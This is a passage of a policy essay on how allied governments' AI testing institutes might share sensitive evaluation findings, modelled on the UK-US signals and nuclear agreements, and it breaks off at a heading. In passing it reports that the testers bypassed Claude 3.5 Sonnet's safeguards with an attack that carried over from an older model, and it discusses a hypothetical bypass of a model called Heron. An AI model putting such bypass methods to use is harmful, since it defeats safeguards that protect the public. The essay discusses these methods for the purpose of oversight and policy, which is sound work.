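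Under the 1956 redraft, each country also posts a senior liaison officer to the other. Liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the partner's agencies that produce communications intelligence, except areas holding material the partner does not exchange. Specialists can work inside the other country's agency, and the agreement encourages short visits to solve particular problems. AI institutes may need these staff exchanges more than they need markings. An American tester working in AISI's office could watch the Heron test, ask why the tools raised the score so much and spot an error that would never show in a written report.

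The 1946 security rules go beyond need-to-know and limit the intelligence to people formally briefed on its source. Each government keeps a complete list of them and tells its partner which departments they work in and roughly how many there are. If a commander who isn't on the list urgently needs a warning, the sender must word it so that nobody can trace it to an intercepted message. In wartime, forces should if possible send a reconnaissance flight before attacking a target they found by codebreaking, so that the enemy thinks the aircraft found it.

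These precautions protect the source. An enemy who learns that Britain has read a message can change the cipher, and Britain can then no longer read later messages. AI findings seldom have a source that can be lost this way. If Japan learns that Heron can attack water plants, Heron does not become harder to test. A careless warning could reveal a private test question or the elicitation method, but a tester can usually leave those out. The case for strict control over onward sharing is therefore weaker for the basic fact that a model has a dangerous capability than for an intercepted message, and about as strong for a working bypass.

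The rules also require anyone who knows the intelligence to keep quiet about it, even if a newspaper prints it, until an official notice releases them from this duty. For AI testers this could become absurd. If a university team published Heron's safeguard bypass, AISI's staff could not confirm it or correct mistakes in the paper, while everyone else discussed it.

As with the nuclear treaty, no court enforces any of this between the governments. The agreement allows either side to terminate it at any time on notice. Short of that, a government that feels let down can send less without having to explain why.

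### How the system has worked under strain

In February 1985, New Zealand's Labour government under David Lange refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would not say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States responded by cutting back military cooperation and intelligence sharing, although New Zealand had not leaked anything, and in 1986 it suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand. New Zealand still remained in the five-country signals intelligence arrangement. The journalist Nicky Hager, who interviewed intelligence staff for his book *Secret Power* (1996), argued that the signals agencies kept working together much more closely than politicians let the public believe. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, intelligence ties were fully restored in 2009.

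The case of Binyam Mohamed tested whether a government can keep its promise when its own judges disagree. Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay in 2008 when his lawyers asked the High Court in London for documents that might show that Americans had mistreated him. The judges wrote seven short paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told British intelligence about his treatment, then left them out of the published judgment. David Miliband, the foreign secretary, fought to keep them out, arguing that the United States would share less if British courts overrode an ally's control of its intelligence. The Court of Appeal ruled against him in February 2010, and the government published the paragraphs the same day.

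The court accepted that originator control had some value, but it gave great weight to the fact that an American judge had already made public findings about the same mistreatment, which left little to protect. The White House said it was deeply disappointed. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering this sort of disclosure of material from the intelligence services. AISI is part of the science department, so a finding it received directly from CAISI might get the same protection only if a minister certified that disclosure would damage national security or foreign relations. A British promise to protect American findings should probably settle that point in advance.

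Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 went in the other direction. Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied a vast number of files, many of them British, and gave them to journalists. A senior British official told the High Court that the material police seized at Heathrow from one journalist's partner included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents. Britain had not broken the rules, but its secrets were vulnerable because thousands of Americans could read them.

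NSA's leaked *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), part of a draft directive, describes policies under which either country could intercept the communications of the other's citizens on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the popular account of the 1946 agreement as a deal not to spy on one another, which appears, for instance, in AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

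There is no public sign that Britain punished the United States by sending it less intelligence, which would have been hard given how much British agencies receive in return. New Zealand lost some access to US intelligence after refusing a port visit, while the United States seems to have faced no penalty from its allies for losing their secrets. Loss of access is a real penalty for a smaller partner but a weak one for the partner on whom the others depend.

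The arrangement came under strain again in 2025, though the evidence is thinner because most of it comes from unnamed officials. In early March the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The pause lasted about a week. British newspapers reported that Washington had also told Britain to stop passing American material to Kyiv. If the reports were accurate, Washington was applying the third-party rule in the ordinary way, and Britain could still send Ukraine what it had collected itself. In August CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had ordered agencies to mark intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN, which barred sharing it with any other country, including the other four Five Eyes members.

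In November CNN, citing anonymous sources, reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. The intelligence had helped the American coast guard stop boats and arrest their crews. After American forces began killing people on such boats in September, British officials reportedly thought the strikes illegal and did not want to contribute. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the story false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters. If CNN was right, the case shows why a country that shares intelligence cares how it will be used. Britain could not control what American forces did with a boat's position once they had it, so the only reliable way to avoid contributing to the strikes was to stop sending positions.

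AI findings would raise the same worry. AISI might send Heron's attack code to help Americans repair their controllers, but an American cyber unit might prefer to use it to attack someone else's controllers. A limit on how the code may be used would forbid this, but AISI would have little means of checking whether the Americans complied.

### What the five governments have said about AI

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies warned publicly, in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), that they expect the most advanced AI models to transform both cyber attack and defence within months. They urge company leaders to remove unnecessary connections to their systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for breaches. One official each from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security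 Agency signed for the United States, and one official signed for each of the other four countries.

National agencies repeated the message to their own audiences. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, refers to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organisations across Canada to act.

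The joint statement contains no test results and does not identify a model. The signatories write that how they share "cyber threat information" is critical to their collective security. That phrase ordinarily covers current attacks, hostile groups and software flaws. It could include findings about a model, but it does not show that the agencies exchange them. The signatories' confidence about "months" is also weak evidence of such exchanges. They may have seen secret results, but they could have reached the same view from public ones, such as AISI's on GPT-5.5.

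Two months later the five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has a short section on AI and national security. The ministers committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. AI was a new heading for them. The UK Government's *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025) listed border security, child sexual abuse, counter-terrorism and foreign interference as the topics.

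This is closer to an exchange of findings than the June warning was. Governments that discuss which models deserve scrutiny will soon want to compare evidence. But the ministers report exchanging lessons from exercises and do not commit to exchanging test results. Interior ministers do not run the signals agencies, so their silence is weak evidence about what those agencies send each other in secret. On the public record, the five countries have issued warnings and discussed policy together, but nobody has shown that they exchange AI test results as a group.

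### Whether Britain may warn Japan

Suppose CAISI tests Heron after its release and finds a prompt that makes it produce working attack code for a common brand of water controller. American officials classify the details Secret, mark them "REL TO USA, GBR" and send them to AISI. AISI would like to warn the Japanese government, because Heron is on sale in Japan and waterworks there use the same controllers.

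The 1961 agreement bars Britain from passing the information to Japan without American approval. Britain would need approval even if it left out the bypass and the code, because the fact that Heron can attack the controllers is also part of the information. Britain and Japan have had their own agreement on protecting classified information since 2014. It gives Britain a secure way to send Japan the information, but whether Britain may send it still depends on the American marking.

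The obvious course is for Britain to ask Washington for permission. American officials have good reasons to agree, since Japan is an ally and an American company may be selling Heron there. They could issue a version marked for Japan or warn Tokyo themselves. For urgent cases, ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* gives criteria for releasing American intelligence to foreign recipients, but it does not give Britain a general right to pass that intelligence on.

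If the answer is no, or none comes, Britain can still press the American side to get the developer to block the bypass. That would protect Heron's Japanese customers along with everyone else, without anyone telling Tokyo why, but the flaw in the controllers would remain. Britain could also issue general advice about securing water plants, as the cyber agencies did for all industries in June, though advice that vague might not persuade a Japanese utility to take a plant offline for repairs.

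AISI could also run its own tests on Heron. Under an earlier set of agreements, approved between 1948 and 1950 and collected in the US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, each of the two governments kept the right to disclose information of purely national origin to any foreign country. Sharing alone did not make that information joint property. By the same reasoning, if AISI had found the flaw in a routine test before the American report arrived, it could tell Japan what it had found.

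The position is less clear if AISI runs the test because of the American report. The result would come from British work, but CAISI could fairly say that the British knew where to look because of its secret. The published extracts of the 1961 agreement do not settle this. Lawyers could argue that facts about a product on open sale belong to nobody, or that testing Heron to warn Japan uses American information for a purpose the Americans never approved. The second argument seems stronger if the AISI team went straight to the same controllers, and weaker if a team that had not seen the report tested every new model against a standard list. AISI would be wise to keep dated records of its routine tests.

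The 1950 agreements also contain a better solution, which let Britain and the United States approve a whole project as "releasable" to a named Commonwealth country. Either could then pass on most material within it without asking each time, though they could still hold back particular items and they reported to each other on what they had released. For privately owned information, the country of origin decided whether the other nation could have it. An AI version might clear the basic fact and the repair advice for Japan whenever a model is on sale there, while keeping the bypass and the elicitation method under case-by-case control. The governments would need to agree on this before the first urgent finding, because the originator has the least reason to hurry when the danger is in another country.

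Britain could also warn Japan without permission. If an attack on a Japanese city's water supply looked imminent, a minister might reasonably decide that lives mattered more than the rule, and no international court would punish the choice. But the United States might then send AISI less, so a British government that depended on American findings would have to weigh the lives it could save in Japan against the risk of missing future warnings.

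All of this assumes that American officials have classified the finding, and they do not normally classify CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI sent AISI the same report unclassified, the third-party rule in the 1961 agreement would not stop AISI from telling Japan. Any limit would have to come from what the two institutes had promised each other.

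## The 2024 UK–US memorandum on AI safety

AISI and its American counterpart made their promises to each other in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what governments intend to do that normally creates no legal duties. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes. *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, a US Department of Commerce press release, said that the partnership would take effect immediately and that the countries would share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models.

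Only a summary of the memorandum is public, in a short UK government note, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), that "summarises key elements" of it. Donelan's statement to Parliament two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeats the note's five commitments almost word for word and adds no detail about how the institutes would protect what they shared.

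### The five commitments

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. For Heron, the invented model that attacks water plants, this could mean that American testers run the same forty simulated plants with the same software and count successes the same way. They would need the British test questions and elicitation method to do that, so the commitment could involve sharing some of the most sensitive parts of a finding. The institutes later shared some infrastructure. By December 2024 the Americans were running cyber tests with agents based on Inspect, testing software that AISI had built and released to the public.

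They also intend to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This is a modest target, because the institutes need no special access to test such a model. A third commitment is to collaborate on technical research to advance "international scientific knowledge", which suggests that the institutes expected to publish the work.

The institutes promise only to "explore" staff exchanges. They could arguably meet this commitment by discussing the idea once and rejecting it. The signals agreement goes much further, with resident liaison officers.

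The most important commitment for secret findings is to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Without that condition, the commitment would cover all six parts of a finding, from the basic fact that Heron is dangerous to the method for bypassing its safeguards.

### What each side may withhold

National laws would restrict some sharing whether or not the memorandum mentioned them. If American officials classified a finding about Heron, they could send it to AISI only under the rules for disclosing classified information to foreign governments. If Heron produced a new nuclear weapon design, the Atomic Energy Act would apply. Export regulations can restrict even unclassified technical data. Federal officials also commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority,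 and a memorandum that creates no legal duties would be a weak source of that authority.

The reference to contracts probably excludes more. AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so it has to offer terms the developer will accept. Heron's developer might let AISI share the score with the American institute but not the safeguard bypass until engineers had repaired it. AISI could then send Washington the result of 14 plants out of 40, withhold the bypass, and still comply with the memorandum. Each institute can sign new contracts at any time, so developers have a large say in how much information the two governments can exchange.

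The published summary does not require either institute to tell its partner when it withholds information. Without a notice rule like the one in the 1946 signals agreement, American testers might not learn about a bypass of Heron's safeguards and might report to their government that the safeguards were sound.

Either side could also withhold a finding without citing a law or a contract, since the institutes only "intend" to share. Citing one may be most useful as a polite explanation, because an institute can blame a company's contract without suggesting that it distrusts its ally.

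A developer can remove the contractual obstacle by signing similar agreements with both institutes and naming each as a permitted recipient of the other's findings. The joint tests in late 2024 show that developers will sometimes cooperate with both governments at once. But each company must agree separately, and it can stop cooperating before its next model.

### Compared with the nuclear and signals agreements

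The nuclear treaty covers several matters that the AI summary leaves out, including who owns inventions. Under Article IX of the *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (International Panel on Fissile Materials), if a British government scientist uses American information to invent a better weapon component, Britain must normally transfer the American rights in the invention to the United States. Britain keeps a free licence for government and defence purposes. AI testers could need a similar rule if, for example, the Americans received AISI's tools for testing Heron and built much better ones from them.

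The same compiled text, which includes the 2024 amendment, also makes the agreement easier to leave than the 1958 version did. Either government can end the exchange of information on one year's notice, without waiting for the end of a five-year term, which would next have come in August 2028.

| | Nuclear agreement, as amended to 2024 | Signals agreement of 1946 | AI memorandum of 2024, from the summary |
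|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Formal agreement between the countries' intelligence authorities, without a vote in either legislature | Statement of intentions, probably not binding |
| Authority to pass secrets | The US Atomic Energy Act permits certain exchanges | The governments' general powers over their own intelligence | None of its own; existing law applies |
| Security rules | Full protection, with standards no lower than when the treaty began; the sender can limit who reads the material | Joint regulations and lists of people briefed on the source | None in the summary |
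| Onward transfer | Only if the sender authorises it or has already given the third country the same information | Only with the partner's consent | None in the summary; laws or contracts may forbid it |
| Ownership of the information | Mostly governments; the treaty divides rights in inventions | Governments control what they collect and restrict commercial use | No rule in the summary; developers own the models |
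| Remedy for breach | Consultation; either side can end the exchange on a year's notice | Either side can terminate the agreement or send less | None in the summary; either side can send less |

The memorandum may still contain the clauses missing from the last column. A short account of the signals agreement could easily omit its security rules, because they are in an appendix. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* records that officials drafted and revised such appendices over the following ten years. The full AI memorandum could contain a paragraph on confidentiality, or the institutes could have agreed on handling rules separately.

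The entries on legal force and authority are more reliable. Governments usually write "intend" to avoid a binding promise, and if this had been a treaty that needed ratification, British ministers would normally have had to lay the text before Parliament. An unpublished clause also could not give American officials a power that Congress had denied them. The entries on security and onward transfer are much less certain, because the two institutes could have settled those matters in a few pages that neither had any reason to publish.

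### The joint tests of late 2024

Within three months of the memorandum, Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 release and shared the results with the American institute, as ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reported. In the autumn, both institutes tested an upgraded Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the models were released. These tests were more ambitious than the memorandum's target of a joint test on a model that was already public.

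The tests were joint in a limited sense. According to the institutes' technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each ran its own tests, and the two worked together to improve their methods and interpret the findings. Staff first tried the model on a practice set of tasks, fixed any faults they found in their own prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. Many of the tasks were agentic. Institute experts also gave Sonnet hints on some cyber tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed.

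The Sonnet tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 tests covered all of these except safeguards. The table gives the main results, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets. In the cyber tests, a model got ten attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded at least once.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
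| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: cyber tasks for an apprentice | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human improvement | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

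Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) on the American cyber test, and the best comparison model solved 14. Its lead on the British apprentice tasks was a single task, five out of 14 against four. o1 made the clearest advance, solving three cryptography challenges that no other tested model could. The institutes received a version of o1 that had trouble using tools, and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* acknowledges that a better-optimised version might have scored higher.

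The apprentice tasks also show why an ally would want more than a score. In November the institutes reported that Sonnet passed 36% of them. In December, when AISI counted 13 tasks at this level instead of 14, Sonnet's score was 46%. The longer o1 report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives o1's score as 46% in its summary but 36% in its results section, and 36% is also the figure in NIST's version. A government that received only the summary would have thought o1 equalled Sonnet on these tasks.

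Both institutes bypassed Sonnet's safeguards, the US institute with public methods and AISI with both public and private ones. AISI had tuned one attack on the older Sonnet and used it unchanged on the new one. On a public set of harmful questions, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in five attempts for 98% of the questions. The attack hardly affected the model's performance on difficult science questions, so an attacker would have lost little by using it. Since an attack tuned on the older model worked on the new one, a bypass may stay useful after the developer replaces a model, which is a good reason to keep it confidential for longer than the model is on sale.

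### What the institutes published and held back

The institutes published their scores 28 days after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1. They named the public test sets and described in some detail the software that ran the agents. AISI described a few of its 32 private cyber tasks, including one in which the model had to redirect victims to a false internet address, but withheld the rest. It also withheld 115 requests for help with crimes, which it had written with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

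AISI published the success rates of the safeguard bypasses under labels such as "Known Attack #1" but withheld the prompts. It did reveal that this attack used a publicly known strategy, so a determined reader could have tried the known strategies one by one. The institutes warned that users would probably find ways to bypass Sonnet's safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had in the time available.

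The most important omission was in biology. Both reports include American results from a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. AISI also tested the models in biology but, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It also withheld its biology findings on o1. British officials may have shown these findings to their American colleagues, who were testing the same models in the same subject, but nobody has said so publicly. If they did, that would be the best example so far of the two institutes exchanging a finding that both thought too sensitive to publish.

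Experts from the NSA and the US cyber security agency reviewed records of the models' actions for the American institute's o1 cyber tests. People who do classified work can evidently contribute to an unclassified test, but their involvement does not show that any results went to Britain through the signals agreement.

The companies learned the initial findings before release, as they would need to do to fix any problems. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but noted that the report did not include them. Both institutes warned that their results did not show whether either model was safe to release. The tests are now old, and AISI has since reported a far more serious ability, announcing in 2026 that a model had completed a long simulated attack. The earlier tests are still the best public record of how the memorandum worked in practice.

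### Renamed institutes and a second memorandum

The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names. On 18 September 2025, the two governments signed a wider agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which includes both institutes and also covers nuclear power, quantum computing and 6G networks.

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" seems more accurate than "strengthens". Under the full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The passage does not mention joint tests or sharing information across all their activities. Officials could do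 both as part of understanding models, but the 2024 summary was more specific.

The 2025 memorandum expressly creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either government can leave by written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the memorandum is expected to end 180 days later. It leaves existing agreements between the countries unchanged, so it did not cancel the 2024 commitment to share information.

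The deal also ties AI cooperation to trade. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement between the countries, and British newspapers reported in December 2025 that Washington had suspended it over slow progress on trade. The nuclear treaty has no such condition. An AI agreement meant to share urgent warnings should not depend on tariff negotiations. Neither memorandum prevented a 2026 dispute over British access to American models.

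### Britain's partnership with Canada

Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership on 13 October 2026, building on an agreement from May 2024. Much of it resembles Britain's arrangement with the United States. The two countries will regularly exchange information about the abilities of advanced models, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also plan to work on common security standards.

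The governments promise to improve information sharing "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office, but the published summary of the UK–US memorandum contains no comparable arrangement for sensitive material. An established channel would give the institutes secure communications, cleared staff and rules on onward transfer, so they would not have to create these specifically for AI.

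If AISI found Heron's bypass before release, it could send Canada the general method through the institutes' ordinary exchanges and the bypass itself through the secure channel. The developer's contract could still forbid this, and the third-party rule could too if AISI had instead received the bypass from Washington. The Canadian institute might also have only a few staff who could read the report, and they might not be allowed to discuss it with the colleagues who would run the test.

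"Sensitive reporting" could mean evaluation findings, but it could equally mean intelligence about a hostile group that uses AI. The announcement also describes what the governments will do, and two months later there is no public example of a finding shared through such a channel. Britain and Canada probably plan to exchange secrets about AI, and may already do so, but their publicly visible cooperation consists mainly of methods.

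### The international network

The United Kingdom and the United States also belong to a multilateral arrangement, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the name change as marking a new focus on the science of measuring AI.

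The members have run joint tests, but mainly to learn how to test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, in which the participants' main interest was method "rather than examining test results and model capabilities". The exercise used public sets of tasks and replaced the models' names with letters. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, with about 1,500 tasks and nine languages. Britain led the cyber tests, on two open-weight models. The United States, which has the most advanced developers, was not among the nine participants.

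The lessons were hardly secret, and they would help an institute run better tests of Heron while giving an attacker very little. When one AI model judged whether another had behaved safely, its verdict differed from a human's in roughly a quarter of cases. Doubling the amount of text that the agents could process in a cyber task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so a careless tester might have mistaken these faults for the model's own.

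UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. They also published advice on particular problems; France's institute, for example, recommended that testers with little time or money first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The next guides are meant to cover agents.

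As far as the public record shows, the Network exchanges methods but not secrets. Members may share more in private, but they have announced no common rules for protecting classified findings, and such rules would be hard to write for so varied a group. Four of the Five Eyes countries are members and could use their existing channels with one another, but New Zealand is not a member, and several members are outside the Five Eyes. If Britain wanted to send Heron's bypass to every other member, it would have to agree separately with Kenya, Singapore and the EU's institutions on how to protect it, and one weak arrangement could expose it.

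## How American control of the models limits what allies can exchange

British testers need access to Heron before Britain can promise to protect a finding about it. The nuclear exchange never raised this problem because each government owned the warheads its scientists studied, and Britain could keep learning from its own even when the United States shared little. AISI studies models owned by private companies, and most of the companies with the strongest models are American. Its staff can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking permission, but they learn little about Heron by testing it. If the developer or the American government withholds Heron from AISI, Britain has no results of its own to trade and must rely on what the American government chooses to share.

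AISI's findings can be valuable when it gets a model early. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK ministers cited the result in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, and warned that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attack than any model AISI had tested before. They added that AISI now thought the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Two months later an American order cut off access to Mythos's successor.

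### What can stop a test, a report or an exchange

A finding about Heron would be subject to five kinds of control. They differ in whether they can stop the test, a report to British ministers or the public, or an exchange with an ally.

| Control | Can it stop AISI testing? | Can it stop AISI reporting a result? | Can it stop AISI passing a result to an ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's consent | Yes | Not once AISI has the result | Not once AISI has the result |
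| Confidentiality terms and trade secrets | No | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's lack of legal power | It lets the developer refuse | It lets the developer demand silence as a condition | It lets the developer choose which allies may know |
| US export controls | Yes | Probably not, for a basic warning or a score | Possibly, for technical details such as attack code |
| White House requests | Yes, if the developer complies | Not directly | Not directly, though AISI may fear losing the next model |

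AISI tests unreleased models because developers agree to lend them, and some developers also provide help that ordinary customers don't get. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI documents, non-public tools and details of their safeguards, in work the two companies described in October 2025. A refusal would therefore still limit AISI's testing after launch, when it can buy access to Heron like any other customer. Without the developer's help, its testers would need longer to find the safeguard bypass and might never see what Heron can do with its safeguards switched off.

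A developer that agrees to a test can set terms for what AISI may keep, when it may publish and who else may see the results. The 2024 memorandum allows for these limits by making sharing subject to contracts.

Some of what AISI learns may also be a trade secret, such as the design of the filter that screens Heron's answers. English courts protect confidential information even without a contract, but they allow disclosure when the public interest justifies it. If AISI disclosed such information because an attack on a waterworks looked imminent, it would probably win in court, but the developer would probably be much less willing to lend it the next model.

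The British government may keep even the existence of a test private. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, answered a parliamentary question about whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. He said that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An ally unaware that AISI has tested Heron will not know to ask for the result.

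AISI could refuse the worst of these terms if it had a legal right to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it one would take legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie was still urging the government to do so in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, written when Andy Burnham was prime minister or likely to become prime minister.

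A British law might help less than its supporters hope. Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act already allow the EU's AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Yet the EU got its offer of access to Mythos in early June 2026 through weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later because of the American order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company break American law, and it would have little leverage over a model not yet offered to British customers. It would have the most leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company.

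American export law covers technology as well as goods, and it can still apply once the technology is abroad, so a British recipient may need an American licence to send it on to Japan. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

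If the model is the controlled item, these rules can stop a test, but it is less clear whether they also restrict sharing the result. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a theory, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop another controlled item. Under that theory, sharing Heron's attack code with an ally might require a licence, but sharing the score of 14 out of 40 would not.

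White House requests have no legal force of their own, but developers have good reasons to comply. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, by July 2026, companies needed government approval for their lists of partners who could use certain advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but the government can command what a company declines to offer, as RUSI's analysis points out and as Anthropic had learned in June.

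### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded relative of its restricted Mythos 5. AISI, the American government and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None had found a method that unlocked a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

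On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the warning to an American company that had contacted senior officials. Commerce cited as legal authority both its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such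 as China and Russia.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists also asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took away a defensive tool while America's adversaries were advancing (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

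As written, the order applied to AISI testers as well as to hackers in Moscow. According to *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026), Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but reports at the time suggested that Washington would not grant Britain's. The order also made the finding behind it harder to check. Even if American officials had sent AISI the bypass, British testers could not have tried it, because Anthropic had switched the model off.

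On 26 June Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but only American organisations regained access. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and SC Magazine UK reported that users' nationality would be checked. Mythos 5 returned only for approved organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to add international partners.

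Many lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was less sceptical, calling the authority plausible and the facts unclear. A legal software company sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. These doubts would not have helped AISI much, because the order took effect within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

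Observers disagree about what the episode revealed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares the American position to Iran's at the Strait of Hormuz, a chokepoint that one country can open or close at will. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that officials were trying to deal with a safety problem and used export control because no other legal tool was ready, so the harm to foreigners was accidental. The second reading seems more convincing for June, since Americans lost access to the models too, but it does not explain what happened in September.

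### The September request

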